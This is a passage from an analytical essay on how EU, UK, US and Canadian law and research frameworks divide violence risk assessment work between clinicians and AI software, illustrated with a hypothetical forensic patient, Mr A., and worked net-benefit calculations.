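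A one-page summary of Mr A.'s violence is harder to classify. Under the draft, output that informs a person's assessment is preparatory only if it is a general input, such as references to the relevant law, and not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The summary is specific to Mr A. but needn't recommend or evaluate anything. A developer could argue that it is file handling, and a regulator could reply that nobody can reduce 2,000 pages to one without deciding what is useful.

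### Profiling, and why a human reviewer doesn't change the category

A system loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their health, reliability or behaviour. The Commission considers a tool to be profiling if it estimates a defendant's likelihood of reoffending for a criminal court.

Rating Mr A.'s insight or violent ideation is probably profiling too, because the system would be evaluating his state of mind to help predict what he will do. Counting his assaults is closer to simple classification, which isn't necessarily profiling, although the purpose of the count matters. On this reading, the EU draws its line before most presence ratings, close to where the assistant psychologist at the State Hospital in Scotland stops. Acklin and colleagues' wording puts the line later, because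 it allows AI to assist with coding.

The Commission considers human involvement relevant to classification only as evidence that the system's own task is preparatory or otherwise exempt, so keeping a clinician in charge does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. A company couldn't satisfy the Act merely by adding a button for clinician approval. It also couldn't claim an exemption for the search by selling the search, the ratings and the formulation as three separate modules. If the modules work together and their joint output materially influences the decision, the Commission would treat them as one system.

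Another of the exemptions covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. Under the draft, this includes software that flags contradictions in finished work or links the work's conclusions to the records, but not software that proposes a substantially different answer. Acklin and colleagues recommend that the clinician rate every item before consulting the AI. In that procedure, a program that reported "page 212 does not support this statement" could qualify, but one that produced its own 20 ratings probably couldn't, and the profiling rule would exclude it anyway.

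A further exemption covers systems that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. It might apply to software that alerts an assessor who has chosen low risk when colleagues usually chose high for patients with similar ratings. The assessment must already be complete, and the software may not propose a new one. The Commission gives the example of a system that checks the quality of past benefit decisions without suggesting outcomes in live cases, so it is doubtful that the exemption would cover a warning about Mr A. while his leave was still undecided.

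These exemptions do not apply to systems that are high-risk by the Act's other route, which covers certain regulated products, including medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale. If a hospital's risk software were such a device, it would be high-risk even if its task were only preparatory.

The provider makes the first classification. A provider that claims an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. If a company presents its general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would regard those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. A hospital can also take on a provider's duties by turning a general model into a high-risk tool. It might do this by giving a chatbot a guide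 to the HCR-20V3 and adopting the chatbot for official risk ratings.

### Oversight, the ban on prediction from profiling alone, and the new dates

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. Under the article, they should also be aware of automation bias. But doctors in the trials of faulty advice were also free to ignore the advice, and it still misled some of them.

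Article 5 bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or an assessment of their personality, however good the oversight. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Mr A.'s two assaults are facts of that kind. A system that used only diagnosis and personality traits to predict crime by a patient who had never broken the law could fall under the ban. The Commission likewise stresses in its examples that the people assessed by probation and prison tools have a conviction or are in detention on suspicion of an offence.

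The ban has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation did not change the exemption for preparatory tasks.

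Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A prison service could therefore adopt a risk tool in November 2027 and use the same design for more than two and a half years before the duties applied.

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026, about three months late. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even a final version would not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority over what counts as preparatory.

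### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that a law authorises with safeguards, and the conditions are tighter for health data. A hospital might think that Article 22 does not apply to Mr A., because a clinician signs every assessment.

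The Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. It explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it had merely supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

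The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Mr A. could face the same difficulty, because the leave panel could tell him that the system rated him high risk, but perhaps only the company that built it could say why.

If clinicians nearly always accepted a suggested risk level, and leave nearly always depended on it, a patient could argue that the suggestion was the decision, and the clinician's signature would not be enough to defeat that argument. The hospital could answer that the cases differ, because its psychologist interviews Mr A., reads at least part of his file and may have reached the same view independently. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

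An overall acceptance rate may also be the wrong measure. Suppose the system rates 100 patients and suggests high risk for 10 of them. If clinicians reject 5 of the high ratings and accept all the others, they have accepted 95 per cent of the suggestions but only half of the high ratings. If they instead accept all 10 high ratings and change 5 of the others, the overall rate is the same, but every high rating stands. The second pattern is much closer to the SCHUFA case, where the evidence concerned what happened to people with poor scores.

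The law in England, where Mr A. lives, has since diverged from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The new articles allow more automated decisions than before, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules remain stricter for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, so the relaxation would make little difference to Mr A.'s assessment.

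Under the UK wording, the argument would be about what the psychologist did before accepting the suggested level. Interviewing Mr A., opening the disputed note and considering a different rating would be good evidence of meaningful involvement, but clicking "accept" after reading two lines would not. British courts can take the SCHUFA judgment into account but needn't follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU.

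### The Loomis case

American courts faced a similar question about influence before language models were in use. Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. He pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge referred to the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence.

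In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence and allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also cannot be the determining factor in deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and a report that includes a score must carry warnings, for example that the scoring method is secret and that the scores describe groups rather than individuals.

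The judgment binds only Wisconsin's courts. Its requirement for independent reasons would suit Mr A.'s case quite well, since a panel that refused him leave would need a reason other than a machine's rating. But people can find reasons for a conclusion after a score has led them to it. A panel could write a page about his two assaults and sincerely believe it explains the refusal, when without the score the panel would have given more weight to his four quiet years. The warnings are also limited, because telling a judge that a method is secret doesn't help the judge detect an error in it.

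### Whether the professional can check the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition. It must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

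A system that recommended supervised medication for Mr A. and linked this to the records of both relapses might qualify for the exemption, because the psychologist could open the records and check whether Mr A. had stopped his tablets each time. A model that converted the file into thousands of numbers and returned "high risk" would probably not qualify, even if it were more accurate, because the psychologist could not follow how it reached that result. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption to be more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but the statutory requirement for independent review still applies.

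The exemption may not be relevant to every part of a risk assessment. Treating psychosis is plainly medical, but predicting an assault to decide on leave is arguably a question of public safety, and software for that purpose alone may not be a medical device. It could then fall outside the FDA's rules even if the psychologist had no way to check it.

Courts must also decide whether they can rely on a machine's output as evidence. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* compares the output of risk tools to expert opinions, and McLane's *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?* lists predictions of dangerousness among the kinds of expert evidence that AI can now produce. Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's opinion must be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party that submitted the machine's output without an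 expert might avoid that scrutiny.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It would exempt simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

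Rule 707 would have little effect on an assessment like Mr A.'s if the psychologist testified, because Rule 702 already covers that testimony. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment and Expert Evidence* (McSherry, 2025) describes the present emphasis on SPJ. With SPJ, a lawyer can question the expert who used the tool. Loomis couldn't question the company that made COMPAS, and Rule 707 wouldn't have changed that, because he was in a state court and, even in federal court, the rules of evidence don't generally apply to sentencing.

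### Accuracy as a separate duty

In Ewert v. Canada (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He argued that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known of this concern for years but had not done the research to find out. The Supreme Court of Canada did not need to decide how much anyone had relied on a score.

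By law, the service must take all reasonable steps to ensure that information it uses about offenders is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The court held that this duty covered the tools' results and granted Ewert a declaration that the service had breached it. The court rejected his claims that the service had violated his constitutional rights. It did not find that the tools were biased, and it did not ban them.

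This duty would apply to preparation as much as to the final judgement. A Canadian prison that used software to summarise files could not defend a false report of a threat in the summary by saying that a psychologist had made the decision. By the same reasoning, it ought to test whether the software leaves out more facts for some groups of prisoners than for others. The duty requires only reasonable steps, so an omission that careful testing missed might not breach it.

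### The tests applied to Mr A.

The tests can be compared by applying them to two versions of the software. One sorts Mr A.'s file into folders without leaving anything out, and the other suggests a risk level that clinicians nearly always accept.

| Law | What the answer depends on | Sorting the file | Suggesting the risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's intended task | Exempt as preparatory, unless part of a larger high-risk system | High-risk if the use counts as law enforcement, however carefully the clinician checks |
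| GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the decision draws on the output | Probably not a decision | May itself be an automated decision |
| UK data protection law | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Probably not a decision | Depends on what the clinician does before accepting |
| FDA exemption | Whether the professional can check the basis | Probably not a medical device | If the purpose is medical, exempt only if the clinician can review the basis |
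| State v. Loomis | Whether the score determines the outcome | Not addressed | Allowed if other reasons independently support the decision |
| Ewert v. Canada | Whether the service took reasonable steps to ensure accuracy | Duty applies | Duty applies |

A company and a hospital can apply a test based on the task before anyone uses the system. They can't know in advance how strongly clinicians will rely on the system, and to measure this afterwards they would need records of what clinicians thought before they saw the output, which few services keep. But the task is a poor guide to how much the system influences a decision. A suggested rating that a psychologist rejects half the time may affect Mr A. less than an exempt chronology that the psychologist never questions.

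Before buying a system, a hospital can also try to trace a sample of its statements to their sources, to find out whether a professional could check what they are based on. Success shows only that checking is possible, and a busy psychologist may still not do it.

Omissions are the hardest case for most of these laws. Suppose the system lists incidents but leaves out the brother's letter about Mr A. hiding his tablets. The provider might still describe the task as indexing. The list contains no score on which a decision could draw strongly, and the psychologist can check the basis for every entry. Of the laws described here, only a duty of accuracy and completeness like the one in Ewert clearly covers the missing letter, and that duty binds the Canadian prison service, not Mr A.'s hospital.

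## Where the boundary could be drawn

The law leaves hospitals some freedom in dividing a risk assessment between clinicians and software, and researchers have proposed several rules for doing so. Acklin and colleagues divide the work by step, Hudon by how easily someone can check it, and Farber by who goes first. Abreu Filho (2026), in *Large Language Models in Forensic Analysis*, would admit a machine's contribution if it does more good than harm and its evidence is sound. A fifth rule follows from research on mechanical combination. The clinician rates the risk factors and a formula combines them, which reverses Acklin and colleagues' division.

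### Dividing the work by step

Under the step rule, the machine gathers and codes the evidence, and the clinician weights and combines it. Staff can apply this rule before they start, without measuring anything or guessing how much a psychologist will rely on a summary. Hospitals where assistants already review files would hardly need to change their routine. The division also makes up for the limits of human memory. Acklin and colleagues point out that people can hold only a limited amount in mind at once and tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Software can keep track of the facts and the research while the psychologist thinks about what they mean for Mr A.

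The step rule's main weakness is that it treats gathering information as neutral. *Threats to Objectivity in Risk Assessment for Individuals with Borderline Personality Disorder* (2026) warns that interference with data collection, including record review, can bias a forensic evaluation. If the AI misses the letter about Mr A. hiding his tablets, the psychologist can't give it any weight.

A defender of the rule could reply that the machine should also look for evidence against each conclusion. Acklin and colleagues suggest analysis of competing hypotheses, a method of listing rival explanations and looking for evidence that contradicts each one. For example, his medication or the locked ward might explain Mr A.'s four quiet years. If he had secretly missed his tablets for a month and stayed calm, that would count against the medication.

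Acklin and colleagues reserve some of the work for the professional, but they also write that the AI may "directly assist in the weighing of hypotheses", which sounds like the same work. The later TRAP-18 prototype in *AI-Enabled Forensic Risk Assessment* goes further and writes the formulation. Unless there is a reason to stop at a particular step, developers can move the boundary whenever their software can do the next one.

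### Dividing it by how easily someone can check it

Hudon limits AI to tasks that are "bounded, reversible, and independently verifiable". A bounded task, such as listing every incident recorded in the past four years, has a clear end. It is reversible if the psychologist can throw the list away and go back to the file. It is independently verifiable if someone can compare the list with the records without relying on the software. Hudon recommends a written policy under which people conduct the interviews and write the formulation, the reasoning and the opinion. AI could polish the language afterwards, although he warns that even small changes of wording can alter how dangerous a person sounds.

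This criterion can separate tasks within a single step. Counting Mr A.'s assaults and rating his insight both belong to presence rating, but only the count is easy to check. The criterion also fits the evidence fairly well. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a systematic review, found moderate-certainty evidence for documentation and monitoring, and lower-certainty evidence for other tasks. Of its 29 studies of screening and diagnosis, 13 used written vignettes and only 2 were prospective.

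A task can pass all three tests and still influence the opinion. The psychologist can't forget having read that Mr A. threatened someone, even after deleting the summary that said so. Hudon also says that AI must not materially shape the analysis, but taken literally this would rule out useful help. If AI finds the brother's letter, the psychologist can check it in a minute, and the letter ought to change the formulation. A sensible reading is that AI may supply facts but not inferences. It can retrieve the letter, and the psychologist decides whether to believe the brother and what the hidden tablets mean for leave.

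Omissions would still get through. Hudon refers to extracting dates and diagnoses from files that someone has already reviewed. A psychologist who had read the file might notice that the letter was missing, but the AI would then have saved them little reading. Hudon acknowledges that he inferred some of his recommendations from principle, because few studies have directly examined AI in forensic reports. His rule may therefore forbid some uses that would prove helpful.

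### Starting from a machine's baseline

In Farber's workflow, the AI writes an initial report that flags the main historical factors and gives a baseline score. The clinician then considers what the AI may have missed, especially recent change, and writes the final assessment.

Farber thinks AI and clinicians have complementary strengths. A language model can easily pick up old assaults because files record them as definite events, but a patient's motivation to change is harder to find in the text. A consistent baseline might also steady the clinician's judgement. A psychologist who has just seen Mr A. have a good month could become too optimistic, and the baseline would remind them of the two assaults.

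The danger is anchoring, because a baseline can bring clinicians' ratings closer together while making them less accurate. This is a particular concern because the models in Farber's experiment gave higher ratings than the criminologists. Suppose two clinicians would rate Mr A. 2 and 4 out of 5 on their own. If the baseline is 4 and each clinician moves halfway towards it, their ratings become 3 and 4, so they disagree by one point instead of two. If the correct rating is 4, their average error falls from 1 point to 0.5, but if it is 2, the error rises from 1 to 1.5.

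Clinicians may also count the same facts twice. For example, a psychologist might raise the score after reading about the two assaults, when those assaults are already the reason the baseline is high. To prevent this, the report would have to show which facts had already gone into the score.

A hospital could try to correct a baseline score that is usually too high, but it would need to know what happened to real patients, and Farber's cases were invented. It could also have clinicians record their own rating before they see the baseline. For Mr A., an informed first rating requires an interview and extensive reading, so the clinician would see the baseline only after doing most of the work, and it would serve as a second opinion.

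### Admitting what does more good than harm

Under Abreu Filho's framework, whether a hospital may use a model's contribution depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common the outcome is locally, and whether an auditor can verify the evidence. The framework doesn't assign steps in advance. The model supports the decision and helps with documentation but does not make the decision.

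To compare the harms, the framework uses net benefit. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain this measure with the example of a wine importer, who has to convert euros into dollars before calculating a profit. Unnecessary refusals of leave and missed assaults also need an exchange rate, which comes from the risk at which one would act:

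net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of people the test correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, and n is the number of people assessed. The threshold p is the risk at which the panel would refuse leave. A panel that sets p at 20 per cent treats four unnecessary refusals as equal in harm to one missed case of violence, so each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive.

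Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will be violent. A test with a sensitivity of 70 per cent flags 70 of them. Its specificity is also 70 per cent, so it clears 630 of the other 900 and wrongly flags 270. At p = 20 per cent, the net benefit is 0.070 − 0.270 × 0.25 = 0.0025. At p = 30 per cent, it is 0.070 − 0.270 × 0.43, or about −0.046.

| Threshold p | Refusing leave to those flagged | Refusing everyone | Refusing no one |
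|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.0025 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.046 | −0.286 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.0025 is equivalent to correctly identifying 2.5 violent patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The test is equally accurate in every row, but at 30 per cent the panel would do better to ignore it and grant everyone leave.

The test is better than both refusing everyone and refusing no one only when p is between about 4.5 and 20.6 per cent. These limits are the rates of violence among the patients it clears (30 of 660) and the patients it flags (70 of 340). A panel that would refuse leave only when the risk is at least 30 per cent has no reason to refuse it because of a flag that indicates a 21 per cent risk.

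The limits change with the local rate of violence. If 5 per cent of patients will be violent, the rate of violence among those flagged falls from 21 to 11 per cent, and the test does net harm at any threshold above 11 per cent. *The Contextual Imperative*, a preprint that proposes a similar framework, calls this the "prevalence trap". It reports that at that rate, fewer than 30 per cent of people flagged by even high-performing models will be violent, and it describes such models as ethically unsuitable for decisions about custody. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool will be useful just because it worked somewhere with more violence.

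The other part of Abreu Filho's framework is an evidence-integrity score, Q, which runs from 0 to 1. It uses a map that connects each claim to its evidence, and it covers four things:

- provenance: where the evidence for a claim came from
- corroboration: whether other evidence supports it
- contradiction handling: what the system does with evidence that conflicts
- coverage: how much of the relevant evidence the system has included

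A good map of the claim that Mr A. threatened someone would show both the night nurse's note and the review that cleared him. Thirty later reports that copied the note should not count as corroborating sources.

If a hospital averages the scores for the four parts, a summary could pass despite failing one of them completely. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 1 and the pass mark is 0.6. A summary that presents the threat as fact might score 1 for provenance, 0.8 for corroboration, 0 for contradiction handling and 0.9 for coverage. It would pass with an average of 0.68, despite containing a false accusation. A minimum score for each part would reject it, but only if whoever does the scoring knows about the review. If the system that missed the review also calculated Q, it would find no contradiction and might give its own summary the maximum score.

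The case for the net-benefit rule is that it tests whether using the machine leads to better decisions, and a hospital can apply it to clinicians too. Critics can object that p is a value judgement. Mr A. might choose 50 per cent, a worried neighbour 2 per cent, and a company selling the software whichever figure makes the software look best. Vickers and colleagues accept that the exchange rate is subjective and recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds.

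Net benefit also doesn't apply directly to a summary, because a summary doesn't flag anyone. A hospital would have to compare the decisions clinicians make when they have the summary and when they don't. Vickers and colleagues suggest studies of this kind because real clinicians don't always follow their chosen threshold. Abreu Filho's demonstrations are illustrative, so they don't show that the framework would improve decisions in a working hospital.

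### Letting a formula combine the clinician's ratings

Under the reverse division, the psychologist interviews Mr A., reads his file and rates the factors, and a validated formula turns the ratings into a level of risk. This would make use of what clinicians notice in person, and research on mechanical combination suggests the formula would combine the ratings at least as well as the psychologist.

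Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, tested OxMIV, the 16-item formula from Sweden, on 1,145 people whom services in two English counties had assessed for early psychosis. The researchers completed the tool from clinical records and compared it with whether the original clinicians had identified a risk of violence. Police and health records showed that 131 people (11 per cent) were violent within 12 months. The published figures give the following net benefits at p = 10 per cent:

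| Method | Violent people flagged | Other people flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxMIV, flagging a risk of 10% or more | 71% | 34% | 0.048 |
| Clinicians' unstructured judgement | 40% | 11% | 0.034 |
| Flagging everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.016 |

OxMIV did better because it missed fewer of the people who became violent. The clinicians identified a risk in only 52 per cent of the people who disclosed a previous violent offence. But OxMIV wrongly flagged three times as many people as the clinicians. If a hospital kept the same flags but set p above about 15 per cent, the clinicians would have the higher net benefit. The hospital could instead raise OxMIV's cut-off to match. Whiting and colleagues recommend the tool for allocating help that does no harm, and refusing leave doesn't meet that description.

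The study compared OxMIV with unstructured judgement, so it can't show that a formula would do better than a trained HCR-20V3 assessor. Fazel, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop OxMIV.

A formula also gives Mr A. and Mr B. the same score if their ratings match, and it can be badly wrong in a new place. Before adjustment, OxMIV predicted only 18 per cent as much violence as occurred in the English services. Violence was much rarer in the Swedish data, and the two studies defined it differently. The researchers corrected the error by changing one constant, but needed local outcomes to do so. They cite a recommendation to test such tools on at least 100 people who had the outcome and 100 who didn't. A hospital where five patients a year become violent would need 20 years to collect enough cases.

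Several hospitals could pool their data if their patients were reasonably similar. The problem of Mr A. and Mr B. is easier to manage if the formula sets only the overall level of risk and the psychologist still explains each man's violence and plans for it separately.

### Mr A.'s assessment under the five rules

The papers don't assign all seven HCR-20V3 steps, so some of the entries below are inferences from each rule.

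| Step | By step | By checkability | Baseline first | By net benefit | Reverse division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather information | Machine; clinician interviews | Machine organises; clinician checks and interviews | Machine flags history; clinician interviews | Machine, if its evidence is sound; clinician interviews | Clinician |
| 2. Rate presence | Machine | Clinician, using facts the machine extracts | Machine, then clinician | Whichever leads to better decisions | Clinician |
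| 3. Rate relevance | Clinician | Clinician | Machine within its baseline, then clinician | Clinician, unless tests support machine help | Clinician, for the plan |
| 4. Write the formulation | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; machine may help with documentation | Clinician |
| 5. Describe scenarios | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; machine may help with documentation | Clinician |
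| 6. Plan management | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician; machine may help with documentation | Clinician |
| 7. Rate overall risk | Clinician | Clinician | Machine, then clinician | Clinician, with a machine estimate if it does more good than harm | Formula |

The clinician is responsible for the formulation, scenarios and management plan under every rule. The rules differ mainly in who reads the file, who rates presence and who gives the final rating.

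The night nurse's note could cause trouble under every way of drawing the boundary. In a division by step, the machine might rate violent ideation as present before the psychologist has seen the note. In a division by checkability, the psychologist would learn the truth only if the index also led to the review. A baseline that included the threat would probably be too high. In a division by net benefit, the summary should fail the integrity test if the scorer has found the review. In the reverse division, the psychologist has the best chance of finding the review because they read the file, but if they miss it, the formula will use the false rating like any other.

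A hospital can combine these rules. The machine could build a complete index with source links. The psychologist could use it to find the important documents, then read them, interview Mr A. and make the ratings. A locally tested formula could then provide a second opinion on the overall risk. The hospital would save less time than with a one-page summary, but the psychologist would reach a judgement before seeing the machine's.

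### An urgent decision on the ward

Mr A. is due to go on an escorted outing in 20 minutes when a nurse reports that he has been muttering about another patient. The duty psychiatrist has never met him and can't read 2,000 pages of records in that time.

The step rule lets the psychiatrist make the judgement, but only from evidence the machine has selected. Acklin and colleagues' full procedure would take far too long. The checkability rule is more practical if the psychiatrist checks only what matters most for the next few hours, such as the last recorded dose and the latest incident. A baseline score would be quick, but a psychiatrist who doesn't know Mr A. would have little to compare it with. A formula like OxMIV takes minutes to complete, but it estimates risk over the next 12 months, so the psychiatrist can't use it to judge whether Mr A. is dangerous this evening.

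Net benefit is useful here even without a calculation, because using it requires the psychiatrist to consider which action they are deciding on. Postponing an outing by a day does little harm. If the psychiatrist would accept 30 unnecessary postponements to prevent one assault, p is about 3 per cent. Locking Mr A. in a room alone is much more harmful and should require a far higher risk.

The software should also be able to decline to answer. In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, Correll (2026) describes a system for choosing psychiatric treatments that may withhold a recommendation when it has too little information and instead list the questions someone needs to answer first. For Mr A., these might include whether he has taken today's tablets and what exactly he said, which the nurse could find out in a few minutes. Correll is chief medical officer of a company developing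 such a system, so his expectations of it need independent testing.

A service can also prepare for these evenings by having the psychologist check a short summary at each six-monthly assessment. The psychiatrist could then start from Mr A.'s last summary and ask the machine only for what has been added since.

### A service with no trained assessor

A small prison has a nurse and a visiting doctor, but nobody trained in the HCR-20V3. The step rule gives the most difficult work to a professional the prison doesn't have. Acklin and colleagues insist that the human rater be competent in the instrument, and suggest building training into the software, with a library of cases and tests of agreement with other raters. Such training might eventually produce a qualified assessor, but it wouldn't help with a prisoner who needs an assessment this week.

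Under the checkability rule, the nurse could confirm dates, convictions and quotations, but might not know whether the evidence shows poor insight. Farber's workflow would be tempting but risky, because a nurse who can't judge the baseline would probably leave it unchanged. The machine would then have made the assessment, even if the nurse signed the form.

A validated formula is the most workable option for some purposes, because staff can enter simple facts without making a structured professional judgement. The prison should compare the formula's net benefit with that of current practice. OxMIV did better than unstructured judgement in the early psychosis services, but it would still need testing on prisoners. The prison could then use it to decide, for example, whom to offer treatment for drug misuse, because an unnecessary offer does little harm.

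For a decision about release, the prison should bring in a trained assessor, perhaps by video, and use AI to organise the file beforehand. Buying a commercial system is unlikely to remove the need for an assessor. *Psychiatric Times*' article on Correll cites a 2025 review of 84 AI decision-support products for mental health care. Only 7 had regulatory clearance, and those 7 had only 5 peer-reviewed validation studies between them.

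### A model that predicts better than clinicians

Leaving the final judgement to clinicians is hardest to defend when a model is demonstrably more accurate than they are. In risk assessment, such models are still largely hypothetical. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found demonstrated benefits of AI in clinical reasoning only for screening and detection in images, such as mammograms. It found no evidence of benefit for open-ended reasoning, though the trial it relied on didn't test whether a better interface or more training would have helped.

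Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would be violent on leave, and that a hospital can refuse leave to 200. The 200 chosen by clinicians would include 45 of the violent patients, and the 200 chosen by the model would include 60. If the hospital follows the clinicians instead of the model, 15 more violent patients go on leave and 15 more harmless ones are refused it. The step rule would still leave the weighting to the clinicians, so its defenders have to explain what patients and the public gain in return.

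Hudon doesn't treat the weaknesses of current models as permanent, so better evidence could change his view of their accuracy. But he also wants an expert who can explain the opinion and revise it under questioning, which an accurate prediction doesn't provide. This is a good reason to give Mr A. an expert who can answer his lawyer's questions, but it offers less support for letting that expert ignore a model's more accurate prediction.

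Farber's workflow would let the clinician revise the model's score, which could improve it or cancel out the gain from using the model. The hospital could record every change and later compare both the original and revised scores with what happened. Under the net-benefit rule, it would test the clinicians, the model and the two together at the threshold it uses for granting leave. A higher AUC wouldn't be enough, because the model might be better mainly at ranking patients whom nobody would refuse leave. The reverse division would have clinicians supply the ratings and take the level of risk from the model.

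None of these tests would show the hospital how to make Mr A. safer, and Whiting and colleagues say that researchers still need to work out how to link prediction tools to treatment.
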